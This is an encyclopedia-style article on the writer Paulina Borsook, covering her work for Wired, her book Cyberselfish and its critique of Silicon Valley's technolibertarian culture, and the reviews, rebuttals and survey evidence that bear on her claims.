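# Paulina Borsook: Wired Contributor, Author of Cyberselfish and Critic of Silicon Valley's Libertarian Culture

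## Early career and the years at Wired

Paulina Borsook is an American writer who has covered the computer industry since the 1980s. Her best-known work, *Cyberselfish* (2000), is about the anti-government outlook she found in Silicon Valley. It draws in part on her years writing for Wired, the San Francisco magazine that reported on and celebrated the digital boom of the 1990s. The book was not a bestseller, but readers returned to it in 2025 after the journalist Gil Duran, who writes the newsletter The Nerd Reich, posted a widely shared thread about it. Duran and others now read it as an early warning about what rich people in the technology industry would do with political power. A new edition appeared in 2026.

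Borsook wrote about a form of libertarianism, the view that the state should protect individual liberty and property and do little else. She shares some of that view. Around 1992 she became one of the first couple of hundred paying members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech and privacy online, and in a 2001 interview with Heise, *The religion of technolibertarianism*, she called herself a fierce civil libertarian. But she objected to the contempt for regulation and public spending that she met in high tech, which she called "technolibertarianism".

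### From Pasadena to the trade press

Borsook grew up in Pasadena, California, among children whose fathers worked at Caltech or NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Borsook (1996), in *Cyber selfish*, remembered those parents as New Deal Democrats who were grateful for the money Washington had poured into science after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They thought government could do large things well, such as building dams or putting a man on the Moon, and that society owed help to everyone in it. They also valued regulation, whether it guaranteed the reliability of their laboratory chemicals or controlled the Los Angeles smog. Her father, one of eight children in an immigrant family, had come second in his medical school class when there were still quotas on Jews. She wrote that he never despised people who had failed to rise as he had, and that this was typical of his generation.

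When Borsook first met Silicon Valley's technologists, she assumed they were like her. They were liberal about abortion and drugs but raged against government, and she could not see why, since she thought few groups had benefited more from it.

Much of her later argument depends on this comparison, which rests on her memory of one suburb. The laboratory's engineers lived directly on federal money, so it was easy for them to feel grateful. A programmer at a private software firm had to look back through decades of research grants to see how the government had helped. Pountain (2000), who reviewed *Cyberselfish* for the Political Quarterly after nearly twenty years in the computer industry, had a similar memory, being used to thinking of the industry as almost a part of the public sector, and was surprised by the politics she described.

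Borsook earned a degree in psycholinguistics at Berkeley, with a minor in philosophy. A gunshot to the head at fourteen had left her with a permanent brain injury, and she credits technical writing with giving her a career when medicine, law and engineering were beyond her. In 1981, a friend at a small software company in Marin County, north of San Francisco, suggested that she try writing its documentation. She later moved to New York to work for Data Communications, a trade magazine about computer networks. She told Bailey it was "stodgy but very respected" in *Paulina Borsook*, a profile for the Independent.

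Working for the trade press got Borsook into events that later looked historic, including the press conference at which Bill Gates introduced Windows. In a 2025 podcast interview with Duran, *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*, she dated it to 1984, but Microsoft announced Windows in November 1983. She had given Heise the correct year in 2001 and placed the event at the Waldorf-Astoria in Manhattan. Bailey says she started at Data Communications in 1984, but Borsook's own chronology puts her first job at a computer magazine in 1983, which would fit the earlier date. That chronology comes from *Paulina Borsook* (Castellani, 2000), a discussion on the WELL, a Bay Area online community. Castellani opened the discussion to readers' questions when *Cyberselfish* came out.

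In 1987 Borsook attended the first Interop, which she describes as the first commercial conference about the internet, and got to know veterans of the Arpanet, the government-funded network from which the internet grew. Lebkowsky (2025) explains in *In Formation Magazine* that she opened an account on the WELL that year because she knew of no other way to get onto the internet. Bailey also gives 1987 as the year she returned to San Francisco. But Borsook has twice said 1993, and she connects the move with the start of her work for Wired, so 1993 is more likely.

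While reporting, she was also learning to write fiction. She began a master's degree at the University of Arizona, disliked it, and transferred to Columbia, where the essayist Phillip Lopate became what she calls the one good writing teacher of her life. In Plutopia News Network's *Paulina Borsook*, she recalled that Lopate told her to stop imitating Thomas Pynchon and write about the false intimacy of the online world, which he thought she had captured well. Her thesis was a set of linked stories about relationships formed through the new technologies. Her agent sent the work to editors in the late 1980s and early 1990s, who replied that nobody cared what a bunch of geeks did and that the email exchanges were unrealistic.

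### What she wrote for Wired

Wired published this work. Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, a couple and business partners, launched the magazine in 1993, with Kevin Kelly as executive editor. Rossetto was an avowed libertarian who believed that digital technology was remaking society, and that belief set the magazine's tone. Telepolis' *The Five-Year Scan*, a review of Gary Wolf's history of Wired, credits Rossetto's "absolute and highly contagious faith" with driving the magazine's whole story. The second issue's cover featured the cypherpunks, programmers and activists who wanted strong encryption to protect people from state surveillance. The founders lost control of the company a few years later, and Condé Nast bought the magazine.

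Borsook's first notable contribution to Wired was a novella, "Love Over the Wires", which grew out of her Columbia thesis. The magazine published it in the autumn of 1993 as its first piece of fiction. It tells of a romance by email, and the reader has to work out who is writing from how the text looks. One correspondent, a poet of sorts, uses no capital letters and breaks her lines with care, while the other writes plain business prose in tidy paragraphs. The magazine's art director kept to Borsook's layout.

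Then Wired put the story on its website, and Borsook was puzzled by how much this upset her, since publishers had been reselling her journalism without her permission for years and she had shrugged it off. In her 1995 essay *Something about Art*, she tried to work out the difference. A teacher had assigned the story to first-year students and forwarded their comments, which showed that they couldn't tell who was addressing whom. The online version had dropped the visual cues that carried part of the meaning. From this she argued that art is not information. Information goes out of date and loses little when copied, whereas a work of art depends on its maker's control over how it is presented. She doubted that art "wants to be free", a dig at a favourite slogan of the digital culture around her.

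The part of this argument about layout soon became outdated. She had half expected this, allowing that better imaging technology might solve the problem. Her point about control did not depend on the software. It also shows that she disagreed with Wired's circle about authorship well before she published anything about its politics. The note at the foot of the essay introduces her as the magazine's only regular "feminist/humanist/luddite/skeptic contributor". By "luddite" she meant a follower of the original Luddites, whom she regards as early labour and environmental activists.

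Many of Borsook's pieces for Wired were profiles. She told Duran that she approached them as a fiction writer would, listening for how her subjects thought and why they made odd remarks, while other reporters looked at the product being shown. She tried to be fair and refused to treat anyone as a hero. She says three readers in 25 years have told her that she plainly could not stand the subject of one of these profiles, whom she will not name. She thought she had hidden her dislike, and the subject never noticed it.

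In the mid-1990s, Borsook reported on the engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that sets the internet's technical standards, for "How Anarchy Works". The Task Force has no formal membership or binding votes. Its participants argue until they reach what they call rough consensus, and they care greatly whether a proposal works in running code. Borsook admired these engineers as much as anyone at Wired did. She has described the old Arpanet crowd as egalitarian, self-policing, generous with what they knew and uninterested in money. Libertarians could cite the Task Force as an excellent example of order without a state, but Borsook drew a narrower conclusion from its success. She told Duran that the engineers' protocols were impeccable but that they had built them for people like themselves, and she worried about what would follow when commerce and less well-meaning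 users arrived. She made a similar point to Lovink (2001) in *Cyberselfishness Explained*, saying that the custom of giving work away suits a small group of scientists discussing network protocols but does harm when people extend it to photographers and novelists who live by their work. By her own account, the engineers found her article accurate and outsiders found it interesting.

She also wrote satire. In 1994 Wired ran "beverly_hills.com", her half-serious treatment for a television comedy about the young multimedia firms then gathering in San Francisco. Nathan Shedroff, the creative director of one such firm, asked who she was because he recognised the people in the piece.

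### A woman at Wired

Borsook's profile of Esther Dyson, an influential computer industry analyst, led to one of the clashes she describes most often. Borsook asked Dyson how it felt to be a woman in a field so dominated by men. Borsook says Kelly responded, "Who cares about this?" She told Bailey that the editors did not want women readers and did not believe they had any. In conversation, she said, people would ignore her idea, then take it up moments later when a man repeated it. She also heard men in high tech explain sex differences using sociobiology she thought was silly and inaccurate.

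In "The Memoirs of a Token: An Aging Berkeley Feminist Examines Wired", Borsook complained that the magazine saw itself as revolutionary but treated women in an old-fashioned way. The essay appeared in *Wired women* (Cherny and Weise, 1996), a collection on gender and online life, and four years later she called it "notorious". Its title plays on her position at the magazine. By her account, she was a regular whom the editors valued so much that they joked they could not put her in every issue or it would become the Paulina Borsook magazine.

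Borsook is the only witness to most of this. If she reports Kelly's question correctly, it could have been an editor's blunt judgement about what would interest readers, although an editor could easily reach that judgement by assuming that the readers were men. She did not think the whole industry had always been like this. In 2025 she told Duran that the older technology trade she knew in the 1980s and 1990s had employed more women and was much less sexist than today's. She said it began to worsen during the 1990s, which would place Wired's launch near the start of that change.

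### How a contributor became a critic

Borsook was besotted with Wired when she joined, she told Scoville (2000) in *Of greed, technolibertarianism and geek omnipotence*, because it was literary, took risks and placed technology alongside culture. She still credits Rossetto and Metcalfe with that idea, which she thinks no earlier publication had understood. She told Lovink that the early Wired was like Hound and Horn and Horizon, older literary magazines with a definite point of view. She also shared one of Rossetto's grievances, against what both saw as an East Coast media establishment, and thought nobody could have started such a magazine in 1990s New York.

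Borsook did not know at first that *Wired*'s founders were "deeply libertarian", and sensed it only after about a year of writing for them. She says she first offered publishers a proposal for what became *Cyberselfish* in 1994, while she was still contributing to the magazine and before the stock market boom.

For the chapter on Wired in *Cyberselfish*, Borsook tested her impression of the magazine by reading the articles, news stories and opinion pieces from its first few years for their attitude to government. She told Heise that the consistency shocked even her, as did the absence of other views from what she considered the first mainstream magazine about the culture of technology. She concluded that under its founders Wired had been "a libertarian propaganda rag" that both shaped and reflected the culture it celebrated. Publishers Weekly, in its review of the book, noted the contrast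 she drew between this party line and the industry's temporary and freelance workers, the "technolumpen", who rarely got medical or retirement benefits from the companies they worked for.

Borsook described this as a simple textual analysis. It is good evidence of what the magazine chose to print, but it cannot show how far the magazine influenced its readers, many of whom may already have held such views. Her phrase about shaping and reflecting doesn't settle that question. The magazine she analyzed had also changed hands by the time the chapter appeared. She disliked the new version too, calling it business porn, stories with one predictable plot in which the entrepreneur is always the hero.

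The closest thing to an official reply was the cancellation of a book contract. After the 1996 essay, HardWired, the book-publishing arm of Wired's parent company, agreed to publish *Cyberselfish*, which suggests that relations were still tolerable. The deal fell through after Borsook talked about the magazine to David Hudson, who ran a website called Rewired. Heise links the cancellation to that interview, and Wendy Grossman's *Bullied nerds exact financial revenge* (Times Higher Education, 2000) attributes it more specifically to what Borsook had said about Rossetto. Hudson's book on the history of the net, whose contents Neural lists, gives eight pages to Borsook's interview and thirty-two to one with Rossetto, "What 'Kind' of Libertarian". John Perry Barlow, the Grateful Dead lyricist who became the best-known voice of cyberspace libertarianism, shook his head and told Borsook she was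 dyspeptic. She accepted the description and dared him to say that her facts were wrong.

Others questioned whether Borsook had ever been close enough to judge. In the WELL discussion, a participant relayed the charge that she was an outsider trading on a famous name, and asked how much time she had spent in the Wired offices. Borsook gave no figure, but answered that she had written for the magazine a lot, had friends on the staff and had worked in the industry since 1981. When another participant pressed her on the Rossetto years, she referred people to her essay and her chapter and declined to go over it again. She was certainly no office insider after 1995, when she moved to Santa Cruz for the cleaner air because of chronic health problems and came up to the city for a few days each week. But her name was on the masthead in the first years, and even Reason's *Cybersilly*, a libertarian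 review that dismisses *Cyberselfish* as a bad book, grants that she was a regular contributor during the start-up period.

Borsook also wrote for outlets other than Wired. In 1991 she ghostwrote an article for an executive at Cisco, the network equipment maker, on the internet's move into commercial hands. In 1994 she wrote a long survey of computer security for Byte, a technical magazine, and in 1996 a study of the independent programmers who wrote software for Apple's machines. She used the name "Justine" when writing for Suck.com, a satirical website started by two employees of Wired's online division. Her Suck.com piece "Nightcrawler" appeared within months of the public launch of AltaVista, an early search engine. Fans built a page called "chez Justine" with links to her articles. Shedroff, the admirer of her Wired sitcom, took her to the San Francisco party where an editor from Mother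 Jones, a left-wing magazine, asked her to write the piece that became "Cyberselfish".

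## From the 1996 essay to the book: what she meant by technolibertarianism

Borsook noticed the attitude she later called technolibertarianism more than ten years before she wrote about it. From 1981 onwards, she kept encountering hostility to government at software companies and trade shows, and among the older Arpanet engineers. She told Heise that for a long time she just made a mental note whenever the same weird thing turned up again. In the introduction to *Cyberselfish*, part of which Mars Hill Audio has reprinted, she says she tried to understand it by going to technical conferences, befriending computer people, eavesdropping and reading.

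### The 1996 essay

Mother Jones published "Cyberselfish" in its July/August 1996 issue. Andresen (1997), in *Janne Bromseth i Universitetsavisa om nettet og kjønnsroller*, copied the full essay to a Norwegian mailing list in an argument about why so few women joined online debates.

After describing the Pasadena engineers of her childhood, Borsook compares Silicon Valley's technologists to the spoiled teenage children of immigrants, who take the new country's riches for granted and resent its rules. She writes that the technologists think private companies can do everything, although research rarely pays off soon enough to pass a market test, and that they object to regulation even though nobody could profit from intellectual property without it.

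Most of her evidence is anecdotal. A survey on the politics of the internet assumed that its respondents were libertarians. When an editor at Byte mildly proposed subsidising internet access for schools and libraries, he got nothing but angry replies. At Lake Tahoe, a rich host complained to her that the building code would not let him change the outline of his enormous chalet. He had never thought about why such rules might exist, and looked puzzled when she pointed out that in Los Angeles, which until recently had none, rich people had built houses that blocked their neighbours' views.

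She worried about where this would lead. In her view, technolibertarians feared government surveillance but ignored the companies that were collecting and selling people's data. They gave little to charity, moved polluting factories to places with weaker laws, and cared little about cities. She expected them to start using their new money to shape public policy, though many knew little about history or politics. She also warned that without more public investment, the United States might within 20 or 30 years stop producing the intellectual property that fed the boom.

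Prospect, a British monthly, ran a shorter version in November 1996 that left out the forecast and the warning about corporate surveillance. Her complaint about manners therefore took up more of the piece, and British readers saw less of what she thought was at stake.

The essay drew as much email as anything she had written, and for the first time readers flamed her (abused her online). Two Usenet discussion groups devoted themselves to attacking it. But young people at San Francisco's internet start-ups told her that they had never heard this version of events, and that it explained a vague unease they had felt. Heise points out that Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already made a similar argument in "The Californian Ideology".

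Borsook's anecdotes show that the attitude was easy to find in the places she went, but not how many people in the industry held it, especially since angry people are the most likely to answer an editorial. Andresen gave her some independent support in a Norwegian newspaper in April 1995, more than a year before her essay. He complained that American men who were good with computers and ignorant about politics set the tone online, and that many of them were libertarians.

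### What the word covers

Borsook used "technolibertarian" in the essay without defining it, then defined it loosely in the book as a pervasive worldview. In her account, it ranges from the eighteenth-century liberal belief that the best government governs least to social Darwinism and anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets should replace the state altogether. Some people have thought their position through, while others have absorbed it because all their friends at work think that way. *The cyberfuture may not compute*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, lists scorn for government and faith in the unregulated market among the worldview's elements, and adds that many who share it are unaware of it.

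In the WELL discussion that Castellani opened in June 2000, Borsook said she used "libertarian" in a "cultural/religious sense", for a set of mostly unconscious shared beliefs, and that it was the closest word she could find. In a talk at Yale that September, she admitted using it in a "weasel-word, screwy way". She had little interest in the Libertarian Party or in the quarrels between libertarians and followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. People with this mindset might be registered Republicans or Democrats, or might not care about politics at all.

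Borsook explained this by imagining how an anthropologist from Mars would see an Eastern Orthodox priest and a lesbian Episcopalian lay worker. The two would disagree about a great deal, but the Martian would see that the same Judeo-Christian tradition had shaped them both. Borsook thought libertarianism shaped people in high tech in the same way. She told Scoville that computer people had often assured her they were not libertarians "like that wacko over there" and then complained that government interfered too much in people's lives, and she counted them as libertarians too.

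In Borsook's account, people could be technolibertarians without knowing libertarian theory. Her chapter on bionomics discusses an essay by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that writers and academics resent capitalism because it does not reward them as school did. She guesses that most technolibertarians have never heard of Nozick but would share his bias.

Borsook had always defended civil liberties, and she kept them separate from her criticism of technolibertarianism. Lee notes in *Silicon Values* (2001) that she already belonged to the American Civil Liberties Union at 14. On the WELL she said she agreed with libertarians about free speech, pornography and the war on drugs. But she told Heise that defending free speech online was a separate issue from whether government should prosecute online fraud or control the toxic processes used to make computers.

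Borsook would probably call an engineer who votes Democratic and supports abortion rights but opposes all regulation of technology a technolibertarian, since she was describing how people frame an issue and did not expect the label to predict their votes. An engineer who gladly pays taxes for schools and public health, and opposes technology rules only because legislators do not understand software, would be harder to classify. This engineer shares the dislike of regulation but doesn't deny depending on government. Borsook would presumably answer that belief comes in degrees, which leaves the boundary unclear.

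Two of her friends are also awkward cases. One, a computer scientist, was generous to everyone and chose to live in a studio apartment without a car. When they argued about age discrimination, he said that if old programmers were worth something, a start-up would soon appear to employ them. Borsook uses him to show that a person can think this way without being selfish, which fits badly with her book's title. The other, a scientist who worked for environmental groups, despised government but saw that companies would not protect nature unless someone made them, and he hated this contradiction.

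A definition this loose is hard to test. Reason objected that she included people who flatly denied being libertarians, and Borsook herself acknowledged that political scientists had found internet users voted much like everyone else. The voting figures don't refute her, because she never claimed that the mindset decided votes. But if neither votes nor people's descriptions of themselves can count against her, she needs other evidence, such as how people in the industry talk and what they take for granted. A team of anthropologists at San Jose State had spent years studying this. When Borsook telephoned one of them, J. A. English-Lueck, and described what she had noticed, English-Lueck replied, "Oh that!" and said the team saw it all the time. This is the best outside support Borsook offers, though it is only her own account of a phone call.

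### The groups she studied

Borsook learned about bionomics through Dan Lynch, an Arpanet veteran who had founded the Interop trade show. Over dinner in San Francisco in 1993, he told her he had become interested in economics. The next day he sent her Michael Rothschild's book *Bionomics*, and he invited her to the first Bionomics conference a couple of months later.

Rothschild argued that an economy resembles a rain forest, with companies as organisms, innovation as genetic mutation and competition as natural selection. He thought government should leave the economy alone because nobody could design or manage anything so complex. A venture capital firm gave the book to its contacts as a Christmas present in 1990. Lynch bought and gave away so many copies that the publisher reprinted it, and an institute formed around it, with an annual conference and a daily inspirational email called "Vitamin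 B". Lynch told Borsook that the idea appealed to software people because they could watch programs evolve from one version to the next.

Borsook thought the comparison could support almost any conclusion. One Vitamin B likened protected industries to Hawaii's wildlife, which had evolved in isolation and could not survive competition. She replied that isolation had also produced Hawaii's unique species, and that Sports Illustrated had lost money for years under its parent company's protection before it became a success. She also asked what a person was in this forest if a company was a tapir. Her sister, who had a Stanford biology degree and a master's in public health, had sometimes sold flowers at train stations to keep her house. Borsook could not see what her sister was supposed to adapt into, since people would still need health education whether or not the market paid for it.

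These are good objections to the metaphor, but they do less to weaken the claim behind it, that central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy. Friedrich Hayek and other economists had defended that claim without comparing the economy to a rain forest. Gibson (2001), in *Perception and Misperception*, also complains that Borsook gives no bionomist a chance to answer her. She quotes Lynch and Rothschild, but only on why the idea caught on.

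Borsook had more sympathy for the cypherpunks. During the crypto wars, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption and wanted its agents to be able to read encrypted messages, while the cypherpunks wanted no restrictions at all. On the WELL she called the government's conduct abominable and said that much of the cypherpunk cause was righteous. But she thought the cypherpunks judged all of government by one bad policy and overlooked the courts and laws that made it safe to do business. She also mocked them as overgrown boys playing at being guerrillas, and speculated about their sex lives.

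R. U. Sirius, a writer on digital culture who had been criticising right-wing technolibertarians since at least 1993, told Borsook on the WELL that she had badly misdescribed something he was involved in. He asked whether the state would find it easier to crush online freedoms if libertarians were less fanatical about them. She answered that the chapter gave them credit for being right and that he should have read the rest of the book, but this didn't really answer his question. One can agree with her that the cypherpunks were blind to what companies did with personal data and still think it took fanatics to fight the government over encryption.

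Borsook's chapter on Wired discusses the admirers of George Gilder, a former Republican speechwriter who had made his name attacking feminism before he turned to praising entrepreneurs and microchips. In her talk at Yale, she called him a sort of St Thomas Aquinas of Silicon Valley theology. According to Gibson, she treated Wired's favourable coverage of him as evidence that technolibertarian culture was sexist, at least unconsciously. Reason replied that Gilder's views on the sexes were unpopular in Silicon Valley and had nothing to do with libertarianism. His readers may well have wanted the technology forecasts and ignored the rest. The coverage shows that the editors didn't think his views on women disqualified him, which is a weaker charge than Borsook's.

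The book has no separate chapter on the extropians, who hoped to use technology to escape ageing, death and other human limits. Borsook also does not list them among the subjects she says she built the book around. The closest theme Times Higher Education picks out is her view that trying to transcend being human is a kind of self-loathing.

On paper, the extropians fit Borsook's description better than anyone. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) traces the movement to Max More, a philosopher who co-edited the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and printed 50 copies. Goertzel, an AI researcher who shared many of the extropians' technological hopes, says that most of them wanted to abolish government or nearly so, and that their doctrine explicitly excluded socialists. When he suggested on their mailing list that compassion might be a universal value, a few members attacked the idea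 and the rest went back to their earlier discussion. Borsook complained of the same coldness, but she was more interested in people who did not realize they had a politics than in the extropians, who held theirs openly, as doctrine.

### Three publishers

When Borsook showed her 1994 proposal to editors in New York, one told her that cars contributed more to the economy than computers did, and that nobody published books about the culture of Detroit car workers. The 1996 essay won her the HardWired contract, which fell through after her remarks about Wired.

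The second publisher was almost certainly Broadway Books. A bookseller's listing describes a Broadway hardback of 288 pages, with no publication date and the subtitle "How the Digital Elite Is Undermining Our Society, Culture, and Values". Broadway evidently announced the book but never published it, for reasons that are unclear. PublicAffairs bought *Cyberselfish* in April 1999, after what Borsook called three years of "book hell", and published it in 2000. One listing for that edition gives the date as 1 June and the subtitle as "High-tech and the True Revenge of the Nerds", a phrase from the essay. The book is better known by the subtitle "A Critical Romp Through the Terribly Libertarian Culture of High Tech". Little, Brown published it in Britain, and a German translation followed in 2001. By then she had long been calling it "That Damned Book". The delay made it look dated, and the reviewer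 for Salon (2000) felt "trapped in late 1996" while reading it.

In 2026 Borsook told Plutopia News Network's *Paulina Borsook on Tech, AI, and Billionaire Madness* that "the seams still show" in the book after three publishers. She called it a "travelogue pastiche", a series of snapshots of subcultures with no main story.

The changes of publisher only partly explain this, because she had planned the book in separate pieces. She recalled on the WELL that she began work in 1996 and floundered for six months. Some time later she read yet another personal ad in a Santa Cruz paper, and the structure came to her as she drove home from the bank. She knew she needed chapters on bionomics, the crypto wars, Wired, philanthropy and how the culture had come about, and decided that if she did each one decently she would have a book. The published version, roughly her thirteenth draft, keeps to that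 plan. It has five main chapters of about 40 to 60 pages each, the longest on Wired.

Borsook also told Plutopia that she had not been making an argument, only being "an anthropologist in a funny kind of way". That description understates how critical the book is. Its introduction calls the subculture dangerously naive and at worst "downright scary", which most anthropologists would hesitate to say about the people they study. In the new edition, excerpted in Literary Hub's *A Prophetic Classic About the Dangers of Tech is Back in Print* (2026), she writes that she never intended the book as prophecy, but the essay it grew from ended with a forecast for the next 20 or 30 years.

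## The argument of Cyberselfish and the objections to it

Borsook repeats five claims in *Cyberselfish*. She holds that a libertarian outlook is the default political culture of high tech, and that the industry resents a government whose research money, courts and roads made it possible. She says the industry's rich give little to charity, and that much of what they give is technology. She traces the outlook to a preference for machines, which follow rules, over people, who often don't. She thinks wanting to escape the human body through technology is a form of self-dislike.

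### The reviews and the quarrel with Eric Raymond

General newspapers and magazines were kinder to the book than libertarians were. The Christian Science Monitor called it provocative and witty, and said it would be even funnier if it were less scary. The Austin Chronicle's *Technically Speaking* said Borsook was right to expose the industry's hypocrisies but was unconvincing when she described such a large and changing population as if they all thought alike. Pountain found her ideas worth the effort but had to force himself through the prose. Even Slashdot, a news and discussion site for programmers, gave the book eight out of ten, although its reviewer was appalled by the title.

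Sincere (2001), in *Cyberfoolish*, a review for the libertarian magazine Liberty, complained that Borsook mocked libertarians without telling readers what they believed. She never mentions the principle of non-coercion, which many libertarians treat as basic, and she parodies a conference speaker's paper on deregulating telecommunications without quoting it. Sincere also noted that she describes the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as hugely funded since the late 1960s, although it opened in 1977. Mises Daily's *Cyberjealous*, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, mockingly praised the book as a masterpiece. The reviewer joked about Borsook's photograph but also made a fair point about her history. Borsook names the economist Ludwig von Mises as the first to set out anarcho-capitalism, but Mises thought anarchists were hopelessly naive.

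Mistakes like these don't much affect Borsook's account of how programmers talked, which was her main subject, but they make her a poor guide to the ideas themselves.

Michiko Kakutani of The New York Times wrote about Borsook's work twice that summer, which has caused some confusion over dates. Kakutani's essay on computer slang, "When the Geeks Get Snide", appeared on 27 June 2000 and quoted *Cyberselfish* at length. Horn (2000) told a linguists' mailing list about the essay the same day, in *Article on computer slang in the Times*. Kakutani's review of the book followed on 25 July. PublicAffairs later advertised the paperback with her praise for its mix of common sense and "old-fashioned humanism".

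Eric Raymond, a programmer and leading advocate of open-source software, answered the June essay the next day in Salon's *Don't tweak the geeks!* (2000). He said Kakutani and Borsook had both projected their own fears onto his friends. He described a gathering of about three hundred hackers in Michigan two days earlier, which ended with a film and ice cream while children ran around. They had collected more than $1,000 to buy him a laptop because they liked him. Above all, he wrote, neither critic understood that the most important movement in geek culture was open source, in which programmers around the world give up their property rights and share their work.

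Borsook (2000), in *Paulina Borsook to Eric Raymond*, replied to Raymond with a mock bug report. She pointed out that she was not Michiko Kakutani and had never written for the Times. She said she knew about open source, having ghostwritten the first chapter of a reference book on Apache, the open-source web server. She also said that some of her best friends were technolibertarians, and asked how many of his were bookish left-wing feminists. Readers' letters to Salon (2000) were divided. One thanked Raymond for sticking up for geeks, and another accused him of rarely looking outside "his own gilded cage".

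Borsook's reply is funny, but it doesn't answer Raymond's best evidence, which is that people spend their evenings writing software for strangers to use for free. It is hard to call them selfish. She could have said that people can be generous to their peers and indifferent to everyone else, and that a present for a famous guest reveals little about either. She had, after all, admired the same habit of sharing in the old Arpanet engineers.

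PublicAffairs published the paperback in June 2001, with updated text and a new afterword in which Borsook addressed what the publisher's description called the "cat calls, jeers, and cries of 'foul'" from high tech. She had already answered many of her critics in Salon and on the WELL.

### A libertarian default

Borsook divides technolibertarianism into a mild form and a severe one, which she compares to bubonic and pneumonic plague. The mild form is political and consists mostly of not noticing what government does. Many of these people deny being libertarians, and she compares them to some women who deny being feminists and then ask for equal pay. The severe form is philosophical, and she describes it as a failure of human connection. Only the mild form could plausibly be the default view in a whole industry.

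Salon's reviewer had been an editor at Wired until December 1999 and agreed that the magazine had been libertarian in 1994. But he pointed out that by 2000 women held its two top editing jobs and it was publishing essays that questioned technological progress. The industry had changed too, and its heroes were now the heads of companies such as Amazon and eBay, some of whom were inviting the government to regulate them. He also thought Borsook used "high tech" to mean people in the Bay Area who had been active in online forums between 1993 and 1998. She admitted in little more than a paragraph that the libertarian outlook was weaker around Boston and at Microsoft.

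Borsook partly conceded the point about dates. She told Scoville in a *Salon* interview, in a passage excerpted on Linux Today (Webster, 2000), that she had written the book over several years and that the culture had "changed a bit" since she began. But on the WELL she told Castellani's readers that the abuse she was getting proved the belief system was still alive. Angry letters are poor evidence of what a whole industry thinks. Raymond's testimony is more useful, because he agreed that hacker culture was "implicitly libertarian" even while attacking her. However, he was a libertarian himself and may have overestimated how many of his friends agreed with him.

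*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a much better test. The researchers drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They tried to survey 4,245 of them in the last week of February 2017, and 691 (16 per cent) responded. The researchers excluded 88 who were neither American citizens nor residents. Most respondents were millionaires. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and they put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

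Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton for president. They were about as left-wing as other Democrats on redistribution. Of the founders, 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76 per cent supported raising taxes on people earning more than $250,000. But they were close to Republican donors on regulation. Eighty-two per cent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

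| Share choosing or agreeing (%) | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should provide only defence and police | 23.5 | 5.1 | 68.4 | 43.8 | 62.5 |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but don't regulate business tightly | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| Do both | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 53.8 | 28.8 |
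| Do neither | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 |

In the book, Borsook calls the technolibertarian creed "ravingly anti-government, and tremendously opposed to regulation". These founders were more hostile to regulation than ordinary Republicans were, but they were not "ravingly anti-government". Although they doubted that government ran social programmes well, a smaller share of them wanted a minimal state than of Democrats in the general public. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, concluded that the usual picture of a libertarian Silicon Valley was wrong.

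The survey cannot show what programmers thought in 1996, and founders are only a small part of the industry. But its results fit a forecast that Salon's reviewer made in 2000. He expected his friends to outgrow their libertarianism in their thirties. He thought they would still sneer at politicians who tried to regulate technology, but would start paying for better public services. In 2023, Malhotra suspected that technology's elite had since moved to the right on other issues, such as Covid restrictions and free speech, though he had no survey to prove it.

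### The debt to government

Borsook lists many ways the state has helped the industry. Salon (2000), introducing her interview with Scoville, mentioned decades of federal money for basic research, aerospace electronics, housing and higher education. In her talk at Yale, she added that Cisco's main customer was the federal government when the company was starting out in the late 1980s. Yet a friend at Business Week had told her about mutterings against government on the monthly conference call with Cisco's chief executive.

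She also argued by comparing present-day places. In a passage that The Christian Science Monitor quotes, she asks whether readers would rather do business in Russia, without the rule of law, or in Northern California, where inspectors check new buildings, most banks are honest and nobody has to pay protection money. When she put the same question to Raymond, she replaced Russia with Chechnya and Sierra Leone.

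A libertarian can accept all these facts and still reject the conclusion, because benefiting from a policy does not oblige anyone to approve of it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He argued that a resident who has enjoyed listening is not thereby obliged to give up a day when assigned a turn. An engineer who used the Arpanet as a student, and has probably paid a good deal of tax since, is in a similar position.

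Some technolibertarians were also willing to give up government support. T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, started petitions with the Cato Institute asking business leaders to renounce corporate welfare. Borsook mentioned this at Yale as a sign of how committed he was, but it also weakens any charge of hypocrisy against him.

Her comparison with Russia has another weakness. Most libertarians want the state to provide courts and police, so that part of the passage counts only against those who would abolish the state. Building inspections are more disputed, so she needs to show that the market could not provide them. Salon's reviewer, who shared much of her politics, noted that she never addresses the argument that free markets have relieved more poverty than governments have.

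Borsook told Raymond that she held her views because she saw the "political blinders" in the culture around her. If she is accusing people in that culture of ignorance, the point about obligation doesn't answer her. People who think entrepreneurs built the internet alone are likely to misjudge what would happen if public research money stopped.

By 2025 she was more forgiving of the ignorance. She told Duran about meeting Marissa Mayer, one of Google's early employees, who had come to California after Proposition 13 passed in 1978. The measure cut local property tax revenue by about half, and Borsook blames it for ruining the state's public services. Mayer had therefore only known a government that worked badly. This is a concession, since it means some of the industry's contempt for government came from experience.

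### What the rich gave

Borsook argues in her chapter on philanthropy that Silicon Valley's new rich gave little and often gave their own products. The tax rules encouraged this, because a software company could donate copies that cost it almost nothing and deduct their full price. She also thought the donors disliked charities whose results nobody could measure. She later told Duran that they gave like a cat that loves you and brings you a dead rat, whether you want one or not.

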